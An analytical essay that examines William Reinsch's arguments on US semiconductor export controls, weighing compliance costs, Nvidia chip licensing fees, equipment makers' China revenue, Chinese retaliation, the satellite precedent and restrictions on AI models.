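Reinsch has written much less about the cost of complying with the controls than about lost revenue. The 2023 paper mentions the added countries and the administration's apparent plan to revise the rules every year, and concludes that effective enforcement had become more critical. It doesn't estimate what companies would spend on compliance or discuss whether BIS had the resources to enforce the expanded controls. Benson wrote that the expansion would require better enforcement, citing Kyrgyzstan, which had traded few chips before an unusual recent increase.

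BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rules, in which companies raised further concerns. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules, and that other companies would "over-comply" by giving up legal sales to be safe. Another estimated that exporters would have to check tens of millions of products and technologies. A commenter also warned that foreign companies might avoid hiring Americans, or keep them away from work they were allowed to do.

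The commenters had an interest in looser rules, and none of this establishes how much legal trade companies gave up. But over-compliance is a somewhat different problem from what Reinsch calls over-controlling. He is mainly concerned with limits that cover too much, while a company that can't tell where the limit is may give up legal sales even if BIS has put it in the right place.

BIS denied that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations and listed the affected product categories. It also gave companies 30 days to prepare for most of the changes. It refused to allow much longer delays, arguing that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

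BIS estimated that companies would spend only 950 hours a year on 3,000 notifications, or 19 minutes each. It also expected 200 licence applications, but didn't raise its overall forecast because companies had submitted fewer than the 1,700 a year it had predicted for the 2022 rules. Companies may not have bothered to apply for licences they expected BIS to refuse, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean the burden was light. The 19 minutes also leave out most of the work, such as finding out who ultimately owns a customer.

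Annual revisions add to the difficulty, because designing a chip takes a long time and the limit may change soon after the chip goes on sale. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800. Reinsch had wanted the threshold to rise as technology advanced, but BIS lowered it in 2023.

### The 695 cc motorcycle

Reinsch wrote about such chips again in August 2025, in a column called *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* The Trump administration had stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 that spring, then agreed to license it and similar AMD chips if the two companies paid the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales.

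Reinsch thought it entirely predictable that Nvidia would make such a chip. In 1983 the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres, and within a few months manufacturers were selling motorcycles with 695 cc engines. He argued that any threshold gives manufacturers an incentive to make something just below it. The H20 is nearly as good an example, with a TPP 1.3 percent below its threshold, compared with 0.7 percent for the motorcycle engines.

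This explains why such products appear, but it doesn't show that they defeat the rule. A rider would hardly notice the missing five cubic centimetres. Similarly, Nvidia had to give up only some connection speed to make the A800. But to get the H20 under the 2023 limit, it had to give up most of the H100's computing power, which is a substantial loss for anyone training a large model. The H20 is a better argument for also measuring memory speed than for abandoning limits.

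### Selling the H20, and charging for it

Reinsch says opponents of the H20 sales think the limit is in the wrong place because it lets through chips that endanger national security. They also suspect that the administration changed its mind because of the payments, or because Trump wanted a meeting with Xi Jinping. Supporters reply that the H20 is below the limit, so it shouldn't count as a threat. They want American technology to become the world standard for AI, which requires selling it widely, and they say the revenue can pay for the next generation of chips.

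Reinsch had used the last of these arguments to defend the policy of the 1990s, but in 2025 he was less sure that sales would influence China. He wrote that Beijing was determined to develop its own advanced chips, and that neither denying it American technology nor flooding the market would change that. He allowed that wide sales might still make American technology the global standard.

He was much firmer about the 15 percent payment, which he called a shakedown. He saw two legal obstacles. The Constitution bans taxes on exports from the states, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for an export licence. The constitutional ban might not apply to chips made in Taiwan and shipped from there, but he saw no similar way to avoid the statute. A court might never decide the matter, since it wasn't clear who could sue apart from Nvidia and AMD, and they had agreed to pay.

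The legal question mattered less to Reinsch than the message that national security was for sale. He argued that if a company can pay for the decision it wants, the result will be corruption and bad policy. This objection holds whether or not the H20 is dangerous. Taking 15 percent of the revenue doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and the government has no security reason to hold up the sale if the chip is harmless.

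The administration went further on January 15, 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips and began to decide case by case, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reports in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times the H20's. Exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The total TPP an exporter sends to China also can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

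The government's share has grown too. In December 2025, Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent of H200 sales, and the following month he imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips. Chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can now collect its share as an import tax.

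## The cost to American chip and equipment makers

Reinsch cares about sales such as Nvidia's because they fund research. He thinks that when American companies lose sales in China, they develop new products more slowly and lose some of their lead. The Chinese and other foreign suppliers that win those sales have more to spend on research. In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, his October 2024 column for CSIS, he warned that over the long term, which he says is only a few years in this industry, the cost to American companies could harm national security more than the controls help it.

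The argument fails if companies find other customers or cut something other than research. It is also weaker if Chinese suppliers would have grown just as fast without the controls.

### What the equipment makers expected to lose

Reinsch expected equipment makers to lose much more than chipmakers, at least at first, because the rules covered few chips and China was already a huge market for tools. The companies' own warnings were consistent with this. Lam Research said in October 2022 that it could lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, according to TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022). The headline is wrong, because 30 percent was China's share of Lam's sales that quarter, and a $2.5 billion loss would have been about 15 percent of its annual revenue. Applied Materials, a larger toolmaker, also expected to lose $2.5 billion,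 Tom's Hardware reported.

Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) estimated that Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Teradyne would together lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year. The low figure assumes Washington would block sales only to Chinese-owned factories working at 22 nanometres or below. Even the high figure is about a third of what the four companies earned in China and a tenth of what they earned worldwide.

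Their sales to China then rose. The annual reports that Rhodium used show that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had earned $15.6 billion there. McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House, says in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that the three companies sold China more than $20 billion worth of tools in 2024. He also says that every major equipment maker now gets about 40 percent of its revenue from China.

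Through 2024, the toolmakers hadn't suffered the fall in Chinese revenue that was supposed to start the damage. Reinsch could reply that the companies would have sold even more without the controls, as toolmakers told CSIS, but a company whose income is growing isn't short of money for research.

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen gives another reason to expect smaller losses. Demand for chipmaking tools depends on how many chips the world needs, so if China can't buy advanced tools, factories in Taiwan or the United States will buy more of them. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from global chip demand and has no separate model for China.

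Allen did find a harm that Reinsch's argument leaves out. American toolmakers' sales to China rose from 1.1 times the value of the chipmaking equipment exported from the United States to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies were supplying more of the Chinese market from factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told Allen that companies originally did this to avoid controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Reinsch had warned in 2021 that wider use of the foreign direct product rule would push foreign firms' research offshore, but Allen's figures suggest that American production moved offshore because the rule was used too little.

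### Chinese retaliation

China's response added to the cost. In May 2023 it announced that Micron, an American memory chip maker, had failed a cybersecurity review. Reinsch and his co-authors wrote in their October 2023 CSIS paper that the review had put $3.3 billion of Micron's revenue at risk, but they considered it a scare tactic because it led to only a limited ban. *Collateral Damage*, a CSIS memo by Kirti Gupta and two colleagues, says the ban probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. The ban can't have contributed much, since most of that fiscal year was over by May.

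In July 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces 90 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its germanium. It also stopped Intel from buying the Israeli chipmaker Tower by letting the companies' deadline pass without a ruling. Retaliation like this can hurt companies whose products Washington never restricted, which makes the total cost harder to predict.

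### Designing out and designing around

In October 2024 Reinsch reviewed three of the questions he had asked about the rules. He wrote that the effect on revenue had been small for chipmakers and larger for toolmakers, and that it would grow. The controls hadn't changed China's policy of developing its own technology but had "no doubt accelerated" it. He called it "more of a mystery" whether they would lead buyers to replace American technology.

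Reinsch was already studying these costs with Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich, who had both worked for him at CSIS. They planned four reports under the title *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They published the first two, on advanced packaging and manufacturing equipment, in 2024. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment makers, funded both.

The reports distinguish two ways of doing without American technology. Designing out means replacing it with something comparable from a Chinese or third-country supplier. Designing around means inventing something that makes it unnecessary.

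Packaging is their main example of designing around. It used to be a cheap final step in which a contractor put the finished chip in its casing. Manufacturers now use it to stack several chips or join them side by side, and a package of weaker chips can sometimes match a single advanced one. Reinsch's column mentions Huawei's work on stacked chips, a memory design by YMTC, and the Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining chip that bonds memory directly to logic. These examples show that Chinese companies can do advanced packaging, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the October 2022 rules, because Huawei and YMTC were doing this work in 2022 and Huawei had been under American restrictions since 2019.

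Designing out is more common in equipment, where the authors see four types of American tools at risk:

- deposition tools, which add thin films of material to the wafer
- etching tools, which carve the circuit pattern into those films
- process control tools, which measure and inspect the wafer during production
- testing tools, which find defective chips

American companies are strong in all four, but they have competitors in countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea. This makes it harder to cut China off from these tools than from EUV lithography, which only ASML can supply.

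Reinsch and his coauthors found that Chinese toolmakers were growing fast. Naura's revenue rose by about 50 percent in 2023 and AMEC's by 32 percent. Chinese companies won 47 percent of the equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories between January and August of that year. Some toolmakers told CSIS that officials were making factories buy most of their equipment from a list of approved Chinese suppliers. Reinsch and his coauthors also worry that Washington will know less about Chinese factories if American companies no longer supply them.

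Applied Materials makes three of the four types of tools and Onto makes process control tools, so both would benefit from the report's main recommendation, to limit further controls that allies don't share. The evidence that American companies were losing sales to third-country rivals also comes largely from interviews with unnamed toolmakers, who have the same interest. The report acknowledges that public data on these losses are scarce.

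Better evidence came out a year later. McGuire cites a congressional investigation into sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to Chinese customers that American companies weren't allowed to supply. The two companies' revenue from these customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 percent. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, and no American company makes the kind China was buying, so not all of this growth came at American companies' expense. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. McGuire concludes that Washington should force its allies to match American controls. Reinsch and his colleagues would rather persuade them, and they accept that the United States would probably have to loosen some of its own rules to do so.

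### Did the controls speed China up?

Allen doubts a simple link between the controls and the growth of China's toolmakers. In 2015, a Chinese road map set targets for replacing foreign equipment, three years before American restrictions on the telecoms company ZTE began the current era of chip controls. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, and 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. Allen also points out that China came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the equipment for making them, without American export controls to prompt it.

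He collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very quickly before and after the 2022 rules, but somewhat more slowly in the later years. One explanation he offers is that the rules made Chinese customers more interested in Chinese tools while cutting the toolmakers off from the American parts and experts they needed to improve them. He says the data can't prove this.

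Reinsch expects foreign customers to act on fear of future controls, and one of Allen's examples supports him. In 2019 YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared such controls, though no significant ones applied to it at the time. The effort occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers.

The two CSIS papers also give different figures for how much of its equipment China makes itself. Allen calculates that Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, by value, and cites another estimate of 15 percent. McGuire gives 14 percent. Reinsch and his colleagues say 40 percent, up from 21 percent the year before. Their figure may be a share of machines rather than of spending, which would make it higher because China still buys the most expensive machines abroad. Value is the better measure for an argument about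 lost revenue, and by value Chinese toolmakers still had a small share of the Chinese market.

Allen and Reinsch agree on more than one might expect from these figures. Reinsch reviewed drafts of Allen's paper, which the RAND Corporation funded. Both think that China wanted independence before the controls, that the controls strengthened its desire for it, and that relaxing them wouldn't end that desire. Both attribute part of the boom in American sales to stockpiling. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, probably because Chinese factories were buying ahead of new controls. In the summer of 2024, the heads of ASML and the Dutch toolmaker ASM said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought.

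Reinsch and his colleagues think this boom hides a falling American share of the Chinese market. Total sales aren't enough to tell whether they are right. If Chinese factories are deliberately replacing American tools, American companies should win a smaller share of orders, even for older machines that the controls don't cover. If the factories are just working through a stockpile, orders should fall for all foreign suppliers and recover later. Reinsch and his colleagues suggested that the Commerce Department survey toolmakers about the tenders they win and whether they are losing sales of older tools, which would provide the data needed to tell which is happening.

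### What lost customers cost

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured what happens to American companies when Washington restricts their Chinese customers. They recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two similar lists, and used a database of business relationships to identify the American suppliers. They then compared each supplier's share price with a prediction based on its usual relationship with the market. In the 20 days after an announcement, the shares fell 2.5 percent relative to the prediction, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or $130 billion for all 156.

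They then compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Over the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to the others. The suppliers didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for those they lost. They also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on the lists, which suggests the kind of over-compliance that companies had warned BIS about. The listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones.

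This is good evidence that controls reduce companies' sales, but it doesn't show that they reduce research. The study didn't measure research spending, which Reinsch's argument depends on. It did find that the suppliers' capital spending, on things like factories and machines, didn't fall significantly.

The study also provides little evidence about the October 2022 rules, because it covers listings of particular organisations between 2010 and 2022 and includes suppliers well beyond the chip industry. *Collateral Damage* wrongly presents the $130 billion as the market's reaction to the October 2022 announcement. Reinsch and his colleagues call the study the best available evidence of financial harm to toolmakers, but the toolmakers' rising Chinese sales are more direct evidence, and they suggest there was no such harm.

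### The satellite precedent

Reinsch and Benson used commercial satellites to show where lost sales could lead. In *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), a Hinrich Foundation reprint of their East Asia Forum article, they wrote that the American industry's share of the world market had fallen from 75 to 25 percent "in a few years". In 1998, after a scandal over two American companies that had allegedly helped China's missile program, Congress put satellites under the stricter rules for arms exports, known as ITAR. The change took satellites away from the Commerce Department, where Reinsch was running export controls. European manufacturers later advertised "ITAR-free" satellites.

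The figures match the 1995 and 2005 figures that Issue Number One (2012) quotes from the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group. The "few years" were therefore a decade that began before the rules changed. In *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, Hoffner (2020) gives a smaller drop in the American share of manufacturing revenue, from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. The share recovered to 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. Hoffner considers the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession a key cause of the decline.

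He also notes that these statistics count revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so part of the decline may reflect orders from before the change. New contracts show changes sooner, and they support Reinsch. American manufacturers won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Satellite Today (2000). American companies probably lost business because of the stricter rules, but the industry recovered, so satellites are a poor example of permanent loss.

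James Lewis, another CSIS scholar, also uses satellites as a warning but draws a different lesson for chips. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he argues for selling China chips while withholding the equipment to make them, and says the equipment controls agreed with Japan and the Netherlands have set China back years. Reinsch's 2022 remark about teaching someone to fish led to much the same conclusion, but by 2024 he was more worried about the effect of equipment controls on American toolmakers.

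### The same dilemma with AI models

Reinsch returned to the subject in his 2026 column for CSIS, after BIS restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. He thought the case showed how strict controls drive customers to other suppliers. This risk may be greater for AI models than for chipmaking equipment, because a customer can switch models much faster than a factory can replace its machines.

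He disagreed with the hawks, but he didn't want Anthropic to sell to everyone. He wrote that leaks mattered less when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it, and that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous whether or not one believes it threatens humanity's survival.

Reinsch thought Anthropic would most likely add cyber defences and testing until the government was satisfied. He didn't expect that to solve the problem for good, because in his experience no technical fix is permanent. He therefore fell back on advancing faster than rivals, which he called "always" the better answer. That answer is less reassuring for AI models than in his writing on chips, because a more capable American model would also do more harm if it leaked.
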